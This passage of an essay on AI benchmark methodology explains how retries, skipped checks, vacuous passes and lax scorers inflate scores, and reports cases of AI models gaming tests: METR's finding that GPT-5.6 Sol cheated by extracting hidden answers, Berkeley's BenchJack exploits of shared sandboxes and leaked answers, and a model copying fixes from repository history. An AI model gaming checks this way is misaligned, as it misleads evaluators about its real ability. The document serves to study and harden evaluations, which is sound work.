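Rerunning a failed attempt doesn't bias the score if the failure had nothing to do with the answer, as when a connection drops at random. But it can inflate the score if bad attempts fail more often than good ones. For example, a coding agent may write a runaway program that uses up the test environment's memory and crashes it, or it may make no progress until it times out. If the harness records these failures as errors and starts again, the model gets another chance, which it wouldn't get after submitting a wrong answer in the normal way.

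A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose that on each attempt the model is right with probability s, wrong but readable with probability w, and fails in a way that triggers a retry with probability f, where s + w + f = 1. With up to r retries, the probability of ending with a correct answer is

s(1 + f + f² + … + f^r),

which approaches s/(1 − f) as r grows. If s is 0.4, w is 0.2 and f is 0.4, the model scores 40% without retries, 56% with one and 67% with no limit on retries.

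The last figure is also the correct-over-valid score of a run without retries, since 60 of 100 attempts would be valid and 40 of those correct. Retrying failed attempts until they produce a verdict therefore has the same effect on the score as dropping them, at least when all items have the same probabilities. But retrying raises the recorded coverage from 60% to 100%, so the bounds shrink to a single number, and readers could detect the problem only from a count of the discarded attempts.

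Retries don't always distort a score, because a company that uses the model may also repeat failed requests, and its users would then see something like the higher score. The evaluator should allow as many attempts as the real system would and publish the first-attempt score next to the final one.

### Two medical benchmarks, two rules

Two recent medical benchmarks take nearly opposite approaches. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 12,484 questions from Japanese licensing examinations for 11 health professions. It counts every non-answer as wrong, whether it is a refusal, an answer that the extractor can't interpret, a server error or a missing output.

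Their two main reasons are that the denominator stays the same for every model, so differences in coverage can't inflate a model's score, and that a model can't improve its score by declining hard questions, as it could under correct-over-valid. Exam marking supports the rule by analogy, because a candidate gets no marks for a blank answer. The rule is less harsh than it sounds because the extractor accepts several common answer formats, including the full text of an option and the circled digits used in the original papers.

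The benchmark leaves out 93 questions that the Japanese health ministry withdrew or for which it published no single usable answer. These exclusions depend on the answer key and are the same for every model, whereas dropping unreadable outputs removes different questions for different models after they have answered.

The weakest part of the rule is its treatment of server errors. A timeout at the provider counts as a wrong answer, although Inspect would record it as an error and leave it out. The rule can't make a model's accuracy too high, but it can exaggerate the difference between two accuracies. Xun and colleagues also removed the images from 2,579 questions and measured how far each model's accuracy fell. Some GPT-5 models occasionally replied that the figure was missing and gave no answer. Counting those replies as wrong makes the models seem to depend more on the images than if they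 had guessed, since some guesses would have been right. The researchers separately forced the models to guess and concluded that the refusals reflected real uncertainty. They left the main scores unchanged.

The other benchmark concerns risk of bias, meaning flaws in a clinical trial that could distort its result. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), ten models answered 14,820 questions about 860 trials. The harness requires answers in JSON and automatically retries malformed ones. All the reported scores come from responses it could parse.

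Huang and colleagues excluded malformed outputs because they wanted to measure reasoning. One measure is how often a model's assessment follows the experts' rules at every step, from individual facts to the overall judgement. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 45.13% of cases, Qwen3 32B in 1.44% and Llama 3.3 70B in none. The researchers say broken formatting can't explain the low scores, because malformed outputs weren't counted.

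This answer is reasonable, but it is stronger for low scores than for high ones. Unreadable outputs can't lower a score if they are excluded from the denominator. Excluding them could still have raised Gemini's 45.13%, if its readable responses were better than the ones it had to repeat. Even for low scores, the argument holds only if enough of the outputs were readable. In the cybersecurity audit, Primus-Nemotron scored 0.0% on a set of true-or-false questions under correct-over-valid, because only a small fraction of its answers were readable and none of those were right. It scored 86.9% with new outputs. With the number of retries and the number of outputs that stayed unreadable, readers could judge how far to trust the near-zero results.

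Counting non-answers as wrong suits an examination or a product, where failing to answer is a failure whatever the cause. Excluding them suits a study of reasoning, provided that there are few of them and the reasons for them have little to do with the questions' difficulty. In either case, a reader who has c, v and n can calculate the other score and the bounds.

### A time horizon of 11, 71 or 270 hours

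The same choice arises when an output has a verdict that the evaluator no longer trusts. METR (2026), which independently evaluates advanced AI models, faced this choice in June 2026 when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

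METR detected cheating in a larger share of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs than in those of any other public model it had tested with the same kind of agent harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
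|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The first row corresponds to correct-over-total, since the runs stay in the denominator and receive no credit. Discarding them corresponds to correct-over-valid, and counting them as successes corresponds to the upper bound, which assumes every missing answer is correct. On the 200-item test above, the estimates spanned 15 points. Here the highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest.

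One reason is that a time horizon depends heavily on the longest tasks, and there are few of them. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The remaining tasks hardly limit the estimate from above, so the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

Each method also rests on a doubtful assumption about how the model would have done without cheating. Counting a cheating run as a failure treats the model as unable to do the task, but it may have cheated on tasks it could have solved. Discarding the run assumes that the model does about as well on the tasks where it cheats as on similar tasks where it doesn't, which is wrong if it cheats mainly when it's stuck. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it never did. The usual method, counting the run as a failure, is the most defensible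 for a score that should reward only legitimate solutions. It is harder to defend for judging whether a model is dangerous, because it gives the lowest estimate of the model's ability and so may make the model look safer than it is.

METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond others in software and research tasks, but it relied for this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. (OpenAI reviewed the post before publication. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

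All three estimates also depend on METR detecting the cheating. If METR missed a run in which the model cheated and passed, that run counts as a success in every row of the table. METR adds that task wording and harness prompts can influence how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced fewer disputed runs and a narrower range.

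## Checks that did not run but are recorded as passed

Many pipelines store either pass or fail for each check and cannot record a missing verdict. A "pass" often means only that no problem was found, so a check that never started gets the same entry as one that ran and found nothing. Reported coverage is then 100%, and the bounds from the previous section shrink to a single number that may be wrong.

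### Requests that nobody sends

Engineers who verify hardware designs met this problem in the 1990s. They use model checking, in which a program examines every possible behaviour of a mathematical model of a system and decides whether a stated property always holds. Kupferman and Vardi (2003), in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, use the property "every request is eventually followed by a grant", written

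AG(req → AF grant).

AG means "at every point of every execution", and AF means "sooner or later, whatever happens next". The property requires an answer only after a request. If a mistake in the model prevents every component from sending a request, no request goes unanswered, and the model checker reports that the property holds. The property is then *vacuously* satisfied.

Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh published a method for detecting such passes in 1997. Under their definition, which *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) restates, a pass is vacuous if one part of the property could be replaced by anything else without changing the result. In a system without requests, "every request is eventually followed by a grant" passes, but so does "every request is eventually followed by a fire", so the first pass gives no information about grants. The 2010 paper also cites Beer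 and colleagues, who estimated that about 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design and said that these passes always point to a real problem. The estimate is based on experience with hardware, and nothing suggests that the rate carries over to AI evaluations.

Kupferman and Vardi note that when a property fails, the model checker gives evidence by producing an execution that violates it. Most tools give no evidence when a property holds, so Kupferman and Vardi's method generates an "interesting witness" for a pass. In this example, the witness is an execution that satisfies the property and contains a request.

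### Empty test suites and skipped jobs

Ordinary software tests can also be recorded as passed when none ran. A test runner searches for tests by file name or function name, and if it is given the wrong folder, it finds none. No test has failed, so a runner that checks only for failures reports success. The Ubuntu bug report *Unittest picking up no test is flagged as a failure with python 3.12* describes a package whose test job ran no tests for at least three releases but counted as a success until Python 3.12 began to treat an empty run as a failure. Python's developers made that change in April 2023 because misconfigured runners commonly find no tests. Another test runner, pytest, has a separate code for an empty run. Its *Exit codes* lists 0 for a run in which all tests passed and 5 for one in which no tests were collected.

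Skipped tests are harder to classify. A later change to Python, *GH-113661*, stopped the test runner from returning the error code when a suite had skipped its tests, because the runner had at least found them. This makes sense for tests that apply only to another operating system, but it lets a run that executed no tests end without an error. GitHub's documentation page *Status checks* warns that a skipped job reports "Success" and does not block a merge, even if the project requires that job. CircleCI, a company that runs such jobs, had also planned to report success, but announced in *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* that it would report nothing for a skipped job, so that a required check has to run before a merge.

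A test can even run from start to finish and pass without checking anything. *RTj* (2019) presents a tool that searches Java projects for these "rotten green tests", whose assertions (the lines that compare a result with the expected one) never execute. The tool found 427 of them. One, in the Apache Flink project, has its assertions inside a condition that is always false. In another, an assertion depends on a list that is always empty.

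### Vacuous passes in AI benchmarks

Tests that require something *not* to happen are especially likely to pass without testing anything. *Doc2Harness* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has models write the software that runs a coding agent, then runs 328 test cases on that software. One case checks that the agent's file-reading tool can't reach files outside its workspace. A scripted model calls the tool on a link that points to an outside file, and the test passes if the file's content never appears in the requests sent to the model. The test therefore passes if the software blocks the attempt, but also if the tool can't read any files.

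Ge and colleagues guard against this with *positive controls*, companion tests in which something must happen. One control opens the same link with a different tool that the restriction does not cover, to confirm that the outside file is readable. Another has the reading tool follow a link that stays inside the workspace, because a tool that refuses every link would pass the original test for the wrong reason. Of the 328 cases, 130 depend on at least one control, and a case counts as failed if any of its controls fails. This is fair here because the model under test, not the evaluator, wrote the broken tool.

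In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) looked for vacuous passes in their own catalogue of automated tasks. In each task, an agent works until a program called a gate accepts the result. They found 47 gates that could pass when the thing they were meant to test was missing, all in code that had passed review. An agent could pass such a gate by deleting the file it was supposed to repair. Another gate was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from a list of real ones. If an invented citation named a series of law reports that wasn't on the list, it didn't match the pattern and the gate never checked it.

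After repairing the gates, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested them on 209 deliberately damaged results, and the gates accepted none. But the same damaged results had guided the repairs, so this test mainly showed that they could reveal no further faults in the gates. When the researchers damaged the results in new ways, the unchanged gates wrongly accepted 23.3%.

A harness can also lose a failure by marking the check "not applicable." *Playfulness as Feedback for Agentic Game Development* (2026) examined GameASG-Bench, a benchmark in which models write video games. Checks marked "not applicable" are excluded from the score's denominator, and in three of the tasks examined, whether a required check applies depends on the state the game reports. In one of them, the check on the game's economy is excluded when the game reports that its shop can't load. Suppose a game passes 18 of 20 checks and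 a broken shop causes one of the two failures. Excluding that check raises the score from 90% to about 95%, even though the shop is still broken.

### Skipped on broken builds

Few people can measure how often a deployed system records skipped checks as passes, because the stored verdict is the same in both cases. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (Xu, 2026) measures this for an AI agent that builds interactive artifacts from users' requests. Some of the system's automatic checks only read the source code, while the runtime checks load the build in a browser and test how it behaves. If the harness classifies a build as unsafe to probe, it skips the runtime checks and records each one as a pass.

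Xu counted a build as broken if an AI judge rejected it or a user reported that it did not work. A build was acceptable if it passed the judge, went live and drew no complaint. The table gives the number of builds on which the probes did not run.

| Run | Skipped, broken builds | Skipped, acceptable builds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 29 of 175 (16.6%) | 0 of 174 |
| B | 39 of 235 (16.6%) | 1 of 315 (0.3%) |
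| C | 20 of 125 (16.0%) | 0 of 124 |
| D | 56 of 360 (15.6%) | 0 of 359 |
| All | 144 of 895 (16.1%) | 1 of 972 (0.1%) |

The four runs cover 1,867 builds and ten runtime checks. Run C used none of the checks from run B, yet the skip rate hardly changed, which suggests that the skips come from the harness rather than from any particular check.

The effect on a check's performance follows from a short calculation. Let s₁ be the share of broken builds on which the check does not run. Let TPR_run be its true positive rate where it does run, i.e. the share of those broken builds that it flags. The check can't flag a build it never ran on, so the share of *all* broken builds that it flags in operation is

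TPR_op = (1 − s₁) × TPR_run.

With s₁ at 16%, the harness runs the check on 840 of every 1,000 broken builds. A check that catches 90% of those catches 756 and misses 84. The harness never runs it on the other 160, so 244 broken builds are recorded as passed. Since TPR_run can't exceed 1, TPR_op can't exceed 1 − s₁, so even a perfect check would catch only about 84% of the broken builds.

Running the check on the skipped builds would catch 144 more if it did equally well on them, which is uncertain because they may be the hardest to probe safely. Halving its misses on the builds where it ran would catch 42 more. Someone who saw only the 75.6% might try to improve the check rather than run it on more builds.

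Xu calls the mechanism *failure-correlated execution censoring*, meaning that a check becomes less likely to run as the fault it looks for becomes more severe. The harness recorded the skips as passes, although they would have made a useful alarm. Xu compares checks by subtracting the share of acceptable builds that a check flags from the share of broken builds that it flags. If the harness had flagged every skipped build in run B, this difference would have been 16.3 points. Only two of the 13 checks in the study did better, at 22.0 and 16.6 points.

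### Checks that cannot find the fault

Some checks in the same suite ran but gave no useful information. Two of them were supposed to detect blank or single-colour screens. The detector samples a sparse grid of points and raises an alarm only if they all have nearly the same colour. Human reviewers labelled 90 of 239 screenshots as blank, and the detector flagged none of the 90, which puts the 95% upper limit on its detection rate for blank screens at 3.3%.

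Changing the threshold would not have helped much. Blank screens tended to be darker, but the best threshold for average brightness would have flagged 66% of the acceptable screens while catching 84% of the blank ones. The detector needs to measure something other than average brightness.

Three of the 13 checks never flagged a build in Xu's samples. Another three flagged at least 96% of both the broken and the acceptable builds, so they couldn't distinguish the two either. The number of checks listed is therefore a poor measure of how much checking a build receives.

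The AI judge stores a verdict and a list of issues for each build. Across tens of thousands of builds, 32.5% of rejections listed no issue. There may have been good reasons for these rejections, but the record doesn't include them. By contrast, only 0.1% of acceptances listed a critical issue.

The study covers one product over a short period, and Xu chose the builds for convenience. The four runs may share builds, so they are weaker evidence than four independent samples, and the table's combined row is only a summary. The labels are also approximate. If the judge wrongly rejected some working builds, and the harness skipped none of those, the true skip rate among broken builds is higher than 16% and the ceiling is lower. For example, if a fifth of the 895 "broken" builds worked, the rate would be 144/716, or 20%, and the ceiling 80%. Broken builds that nobody complained about would move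 both figures the other way. The exact ceiling is specific to this product, but the formula holds wherever a harness records a skipped check as a pass.

### When a security scan comes back empty

An empty report from a security scanner looks like a good result, so the scanner's own failures can easily be mistaken for success. Evron (2026), in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, examined 12 open-source tools that use language models to find vulnerabilities in code. An empty report from such a tool may mean that the code is clean, that the model read the vulnerable code and missed the problem, that the code never reached the model, or that a later step discarded the finding. Evron identified 13 points at which the software around the model can lose a vulnerability, mostly by reading each tool's source code at a fixed version, and in some cases by running a single stage on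 a planted example.

At one of these points, the tool can't parse the model's reply. In the knowledge tests described earlier, an unreadable answer usually lowered the model's score, but here it makes the code look safe. Rivian's ai-sast confirms a vulnerability only if the reply begins with "TRUE", iris converts a reply it can't parse into an empty result, and RepoAudit requires a line in a particular format. All three tools therefore record "no vulnerability" when the model describes a real vulnerability in the wrong format.

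Limits on the size of a scan have a similar effect. OpenAnt, which Evron helps maintain, has an option that ranks pieces of code by priority, analyses the top ones and drops the rest without notice. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review fetches just the first 100 changed files of a proposed change, but this matters only in a fallback mode for overlong prompts. Normally the tool reviews the full set of changes, which it fetches separately.

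Tools that reuse old results can also report a check that they never made on the current code. A cache stores each result under a key and returns it when the same key comes up again, so the result is reliable only if the key includes everything that could change it. In raptor, the other tool that Evron helps maintain, the key covered the exact request to the model but not the version of the harness, and entries never expired. If the developers improved the harness without changing the prompt, unchanged code would keep its old "clean" verdict. Evron ran the code that builds the key and confirmed that the key stayed the same after such a change.

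When Capital One's VulnHunter resumes an interrupted batch, it skips every repository that already has a results file, including any that became vulnerable after the earlier scan. The same error can occur in an ordinary AI evaluation if the harness reuses verdicts stored before someone repaired the extractor.

Some checks never ran. The user documentation for raptor describes eight custom queries, but the developers never added them to the set that a scan runs. Visa's scanner contains a complete analyser for one type of vulnerability, but none of the supplied configurations turns it on. A user who read the documentation would reasonably assume that the scan covered these cases.

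Evron counts a loss as disclosed only if the report, or another documented output, names the missing item or gives a count of skipped items that can be traced to it. A smaller total isn't enough, because a reader who sees "7 files scanned" has no reason to suspect that there were eight.

Losses at successive stages multiply, as in Xu's formula. If five stages each keep 95% of the vulnerabilities that reach them, only 77% get through. A better model wouldn't recover the rest, because the losses happen before or after it runs. The percentages are invented, since Evron did not measure how often the losses occur in real repositories. Six of the 13 mechanisms appeared without disclosure in only one tool each. The maintainers have since fixed many of the faults, including those in OpenAnt and raptor.

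### What a result of zero can support

Evron tested only security tools but expects the reliability problems to extend to other harnesses. The reasoning applies to any test where finding nothing is the good outcome, such as a search for harmful replies or dangerous abilities.

Suppose a model gives harmful replies at a rate h. The probability of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − h)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for h gives a 95% upper limit on the rate:

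U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 trials without a harmful reply, U is about 1%. If the detector ran on only 60 of them and the harness recorded the other 240 as safe, the correct n is 60 and U is 4.9%. This assumes the 60 are typical. If the harness skipped the worst replies, as the harness in Xu's study skipped broken builds, as many as 240 of the 300 replies could be harmful. Evaluators can avoid this confusion by storing "did not run" as a third value. The coding benchmark *Take It From Here* (2026) records skipped checks and harness errors separately from passes.

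The detector's misses weaken the result further. If it recognises only a share d of the harmful replies it examines, the limit rises from U to U/d. With 60 clean trials, U is 4.9%, so if the detector catches half of the harmful replies, the true rate could be nearly 10%. An evaluator can estimate d only by running the detector on known positive cases, as Xu did with the blank screens. That detector caught at most 3.3% of them. With d that low, U/d is more than 100%, so 60 clean results would put no limit on the true rate.

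## Scorers that accept an answer without examining it

FieldWorkArena, a benchmark that gives AI agents tasks from real field work, had a scorer that returned a verdict on every item without examining the answer. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its validation function, which checks only who sent the last message in the conversation. If the sender was the assistant, i.e. the agent under test, the function returns the full score of 1.0, whether the message is correct, wrong or empty.

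A little algebra shows how much such a scorer hides. Let a be the share of tasks that an agent really solves, t the share of correct answers that the scorer accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The reported score is

S = at + (1 − a)f.

An ideal scorer has t = 1 and f = 0, so S equals a. In FieldWorkArena both t and f are 1, so S is 100% whatever a is. The difference t − f determines how much the score changes when the agent's ability changes. For many faulty scorers this difference is between 0 and 1, because they check a feature of the answer that wrong answers can share.

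To repair FieldWorkArena's function, a developer would have to make it compare the message with a reference answer. Wang and colleagues also advise developers to confirm that their code calls the validation functions it contains.

### When the right outcome is no change

τ-bench tests agents on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. Some of its customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, apply the rules and refuse. The scorer then compares the final state of the database with the expected one and, on some tasks, checks whether the agent's replies contain a required piece of text.

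An agent that stops immediately leaves the database unchanged, just as a proper refusal does. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks.

This scorer is better than FieldWorkArena's because it fails an agent that wrongly changes the ticket. The impossible tasks can therefore separate careful agents from overly obliging ones, but they can't separate an agent that checked the rules from one that crashed before reading the request.

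The do-nothing agent looks even better on τ-bench's measure of reliability, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each attempt would pass all four of four independent attempts only 13% of the time. The do-nothing agent does the same thing every time, so its score stays at 38% for any k.

Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that outputs the entire database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. The extra passes came from tasks where the required text is an entry in the database, because the scorer accepts any reply that contains that text. A stricter scorer could require a record that the agent looked up the booking and explicitly refused the customer's request.

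### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned such cases into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They drew on 17 benchmarks that leading AI developers used or that won academic awards, on earlier reports of faults and on their own experience of building benchmarks. The checklist has one part on how developers report results and two on conditions that a sound benchmark has to meet:

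- *Task validity*: an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. Shortcuts and impossible tasks both violate this.
- *Outcome validity*: the scorer gives a positive verdict if and only if the agent succeeded at the task.

FieldWorkArena's function clearly fails on outcome validity. τ-bench is harder to place because the paper's introduction cites the do-nothing result as its example of a task validity failure, but the detailed assessment gives τ-bench full marks for task validity and deducts points for outcome validity. Each reading suggests a workable fix, either changing the tasks or making the scorer require more evidence.

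The researchers applied the checklist to ten of the benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity and all ten in reporting. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a post about the checklist, reports resulting errors of 1.6% to 100% in measured ability.

WebArena, which tests agents on websites, accepted poor answers in several ways. On tasks whose correct answer is "N/A", its scorer passed an empty reply. On others, it checked only whether the reply contained the expected text, so a reply listing many possible answers could pass. The scorer also accepted some plainly wrong answers. One question asked how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer was 63 minutes. The agent gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, 53 in total, and the scorer marked it correct. Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena overstated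 performance by 1.4% to 5.2%.

The scorer of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable web applications, accepted signs of an attack without confirming that the attack had happened. In one type of attack, the attacker makes a database pause and infers information from the delay. The scorer looked for the pause command in the database log, but a command can appear there without running. This fault inflated performance by 32.5%. The researchers found another fault after noticing that agents consistently passed the check for a different attack. The attacked application was supposed to contact a particular server, but the agents could contact it themselves. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10%.

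Some faults lower an agent's score instead of raising it. Changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome browser section. Zhu and colleagues report that this lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points. Since 13 of 46 is 28%, the drop can be that large only if the agent would have passed every broken task.

### The Berkeley audits

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks and ran it on eight agent benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports the results from April 2026. The agent solved none of the tasks, but it scored 100% on five benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants), and 73% on OSWorld.

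Wang and colleagues, from the same group, describe an automated version called BenchJack, which directs a coding agent through three stages. The coding agent first maps how the benchmark scores an answer and where the tested agent's output reaches the scorer. It then checks the code for eight classes of flaw. Finally, it writes a program that exploits the flaws it found and refines the program until the score stops rising. The program must leave the benchmark's code unchanged before the run, start the benchmark in the official way, and use only the information and actions available to a model during the test.

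The researchers ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks totaling 8,614 tasks. Its exploits passed more than 90% of the tasks on nine of them. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploit passed 300 of 903 tasks, all of one type. BenchJack also listed 219 distinct flaws. The ten working exploits are firmer evidence than that list, because a model produced the list by reading the code and some of the flaws may be harmless on their own.

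The table shows which flaws mainly enabled the exploits. Some benchmarks appear twice.

| Flaw | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Agent and scorer share an environment | SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench |
| Scorer trusts results that the agent could have altered | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
| Agent can obtain the answers | MLE-bench, WebArena |
| Scorer runs the agent's text as code | NetArena, AgentBench |
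| Scorer matches text too loosely | WebArena |
| Scoring logic has gaps | MLE-bench |

Only the last two rows concern scorers that fail to examine the answer. When answers leak, the agent can submit the right answer without working it out, and even a careful scorer would pass it. When the agent and scorer share a sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs), the agent can alter the tests or the recorded result, however good the original check was. The near-perfect scores therefore result mostly from poor separation between agent and scorer, and they don't show that nine popular benchmarks ignore what an agent submits.

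MLE-bench tests agents on machine-learning competitions. If the code that calculates the metric hits an error, the surrounding code catches it and returns no score, and a later step does not treat the missing score as a failure. The main exploit, which did not depend on this gap, reconstructed the hidden answers and got a perfect score on 74 of 75 competitions.

An exploit's score is a lower limit on the share of tasks that an agent can pass without solving them, because a more persistent search can raise the score. On OSWorld, for example, exploits passed 73% of tasks in April and all 369 in the May paper.

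### What a null agent should score

A null agent returns empty answers or does nothing, so it takes almost no resources to run. Under the checklist that accompanies BenchJack, developers should run one on every task and treat any score above zero as a flaw in the scoring logic. When Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks, nine had no reported results for a trivial agent. They gave the tenth, GAIA, credit for reporting a search engine's results, although a search engine is not a null agent.

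A null agent should score zero on tasks that require an answer or an action, but it can legitimately pass tasks where inaction is correct, such as τ-bench's impossible requests. In a test of harmful behaviour, it should pass everything, because it does no harm. An evaluator can handle both cases by writing down the expected verdict for each task before the run and investigating any result that differs. Expected passes still matter to readers because they show how much of the score an agent can get without any ability.

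On multiple-choice questions with four options and one correct answer each, an empty answer should score 0%, but a higher score doesn't necessarily show skill, because random guessing scores 25% on average.

Subtracting the null agent's score is tempting, but it can go badly wrong. If the scorer accepts every correct answer, so that t = 1, the formula above gives

a = (S − f)/(1 − f).

If f is the null agent's 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks and S is GPT-4o's 35%, the calculated ability is about −5%, which is impossible. The calculation assumes that when GPT-4o cannot solve a task, it passes as often as an agent that does nothing. GPT-4o must have failed some tasks that the null agent passed, perhaps by granting requests it should have refused.

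It is safer to divide the tasks into those the null agent passes, a share z of the total, and those it fails. An agent with an overall score of S must score between (S − z)/(1 − z) and S/(1 − z) on the tasks the null agent fails, with the range cut off at 0% and 100%. For GPT-4o on the airline tasks, the range is 0% to 56%. For a hypothetical agent that scores 50% on the retail tasks, where z is 6%, it is only 47% to 53%.

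Anyone who has the verdict on each task can calculate the two scores directly and doesn't need such a range. A useful report would give both scores next to the overall score. Dropping the tasks that the null agent passes would hide any damage that other agents do on them.

### What a null agent cannot detect

A null agent, which returns nothing, tests only how a scorer treats empty answers. OSWorld's scorer passes infeasible tasks whenever the agent's last action declares failure, so an agent that declared failure on every task would pass 30 of the 369, or 8%. A null agent would not reveal this problem because it never declares failure. It also can't show that WebArena accepts long lists of possible answers.

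A null agent also does not test whether the answer key is correct. Zhu and colleagues illustrate good reporting with BIRD, a benchmark in which agents turn questions into database queries. Their null agent scored 0%, which they describe as "confirming the rigor of our evaluation implementation." But in the same example, they also report that 11.65% of the reference queries in a sample of 500 tasks were wrong.

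The null agent does expose a weakness in the way they correct for those errors. With e as the share of wrong reference queries and p₀ as the measured score, they estimate the true score as

e + (1 − 2e)p₀.

For the null agent, p₀ is zero and the formula gives 11.65%, even though the agent writes no queries and so answers no questions. The formula assumes that a wrong reference reverses the verdict, so that every failure on such a task was really a success. That may be roughly true for strong agents, but the formula overcorrects for weak ones.

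Incomplete tests also go unnoticed. SWE-bench Verified has agents repair real software and runs tests on each repair. One task concerns missing values in two inputs, but its test covers only the case where both have them, so an incorrect repair passed. An empty repair would presumably have failed, since the original fault would remain. Zhu and colleagues found similarly weak tests of GPU programs in KernelBench.

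Other simple agents can cover some of these gaps. One could give the same plausible answer to every item, and another could declare every task impossible. An agent that submits the correct answer to a different item is particularly informative, because its answers have the right length, format and style but the wrong content. The evaluator also needs a positive control, like those Ge and colleagues used, to rule out a scorer that rejects everything. The reference solutions can serve as that control, since they should all pass.

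### Which benchmarks have been repaired

The clearest example of a repair is CVE-Bench, whose developers corrected both faults while building it. Zhu and colleagues report that this reduced the overestimate by 33 percentage points. For Terminal-Bench, *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) describes an automated check that looks for shortcuts in every proposed task before the task goes live.

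Zhu and colleagues described WebArena's loose text matching in July 2025, but it was still present in the version the Berkeley group audited. The group warns that its findings may not apply to later versions of any benchmark. Readers who see a score from τ-bench or FieldWorkArena should therefore find out which version produced it and, if possible, run a null agent on that version.

Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent repair the benchmarks they had audited. After one round, almost all the original exploits stopped working, but a second BenchJack search found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. Two further rounds brought that share below 10% on those four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The patches are the researchers' own, so they improve published scores only if the benchmarks' maintainers adopt them. The zeros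 were also measured with BenchJack, the same tool that guided the repairs. Bhardwaj and colleagues' repaired gates, described earlier, also had a perfect record until the researchers damaged the results in new ways.

A benchmark can pass an audit and still have serious flaws. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues reported no vulnerabilities in the implementation of SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench or OSWorld. A year later, BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on all three. The benchmarks may have changed, but more likely BenchJack succeeded because it repeatedly tried to break them, whereas a reviewer with a checklist looks for known faults.

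### From a possible pass to a published score

The audits show that an agent could have passed without doing the work, but not that the agents behind published scores did so. BenchJack could read the scorer's code, which a model under test often can't, and its exploits were meant only to get a high score.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) comes somewhat closer to test conditions. The researchers gave three leading models 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work through a command line. The models could not see the scorers' code but were told to look for shortcuts. The scorers passed 4,848 attempts, and a separate model classified 75% of these as shortcuts, affecting 409 tasks (22%). The researchers checked the first 49 of those tasks by hand and found no false alarms. The 22% is the share of tasks that were vulnerable to these models,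 and the rate of cheating in ordinary runs, without such instructions, could be much lower.

This limit matters less when a scorer doesn't check the content of an answer at all. An honest agent that makes a mistake on FieldWorkArena gets the same full score as one that sends an empty message. The score is therefore worthless as evidence of ability even when no agent cheats, although the agent may have done excellent work. With leaked answers or a shared sandbox, by contrast, an agent that doesn't exploit them still gets an accurate score.

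Some published scores included answers that the model did not work out. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. It copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the history of the software it was repairing. METR's usual method would count those answers as failures and lower the score to about 61%. Evidence about other published scores has to come from transcripts of the runs. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, write that the centre and other evaluators have found that agents can use their tools to cheat.

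## Timing work that has not been done

A benchmark that measures how fast a model's code runs relies on a clock for part of its scoring. The usual score is the *speedup*, which is the time a reference program takes divided by the time the new program takes. If the reference takes 3 ms and the new program takes 2 ms, the speedup is 1.5. The speedup grows without limit as the measured time approaches zero, whereas a percentage score stops at 100% even if the scorer is faulty. A clock that misses most of the work can therefore produce an enormous score.

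### Calculations that the compiler deletes

Programmers had this problem long before they used AI to write fast code. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, leaves out any calculation whose result is never used. This *dead-code elimination* is normally welcome, but a benchmark often discards its results because only the time matters, and the compiler may then remove the work that the benchmark is meant to time.

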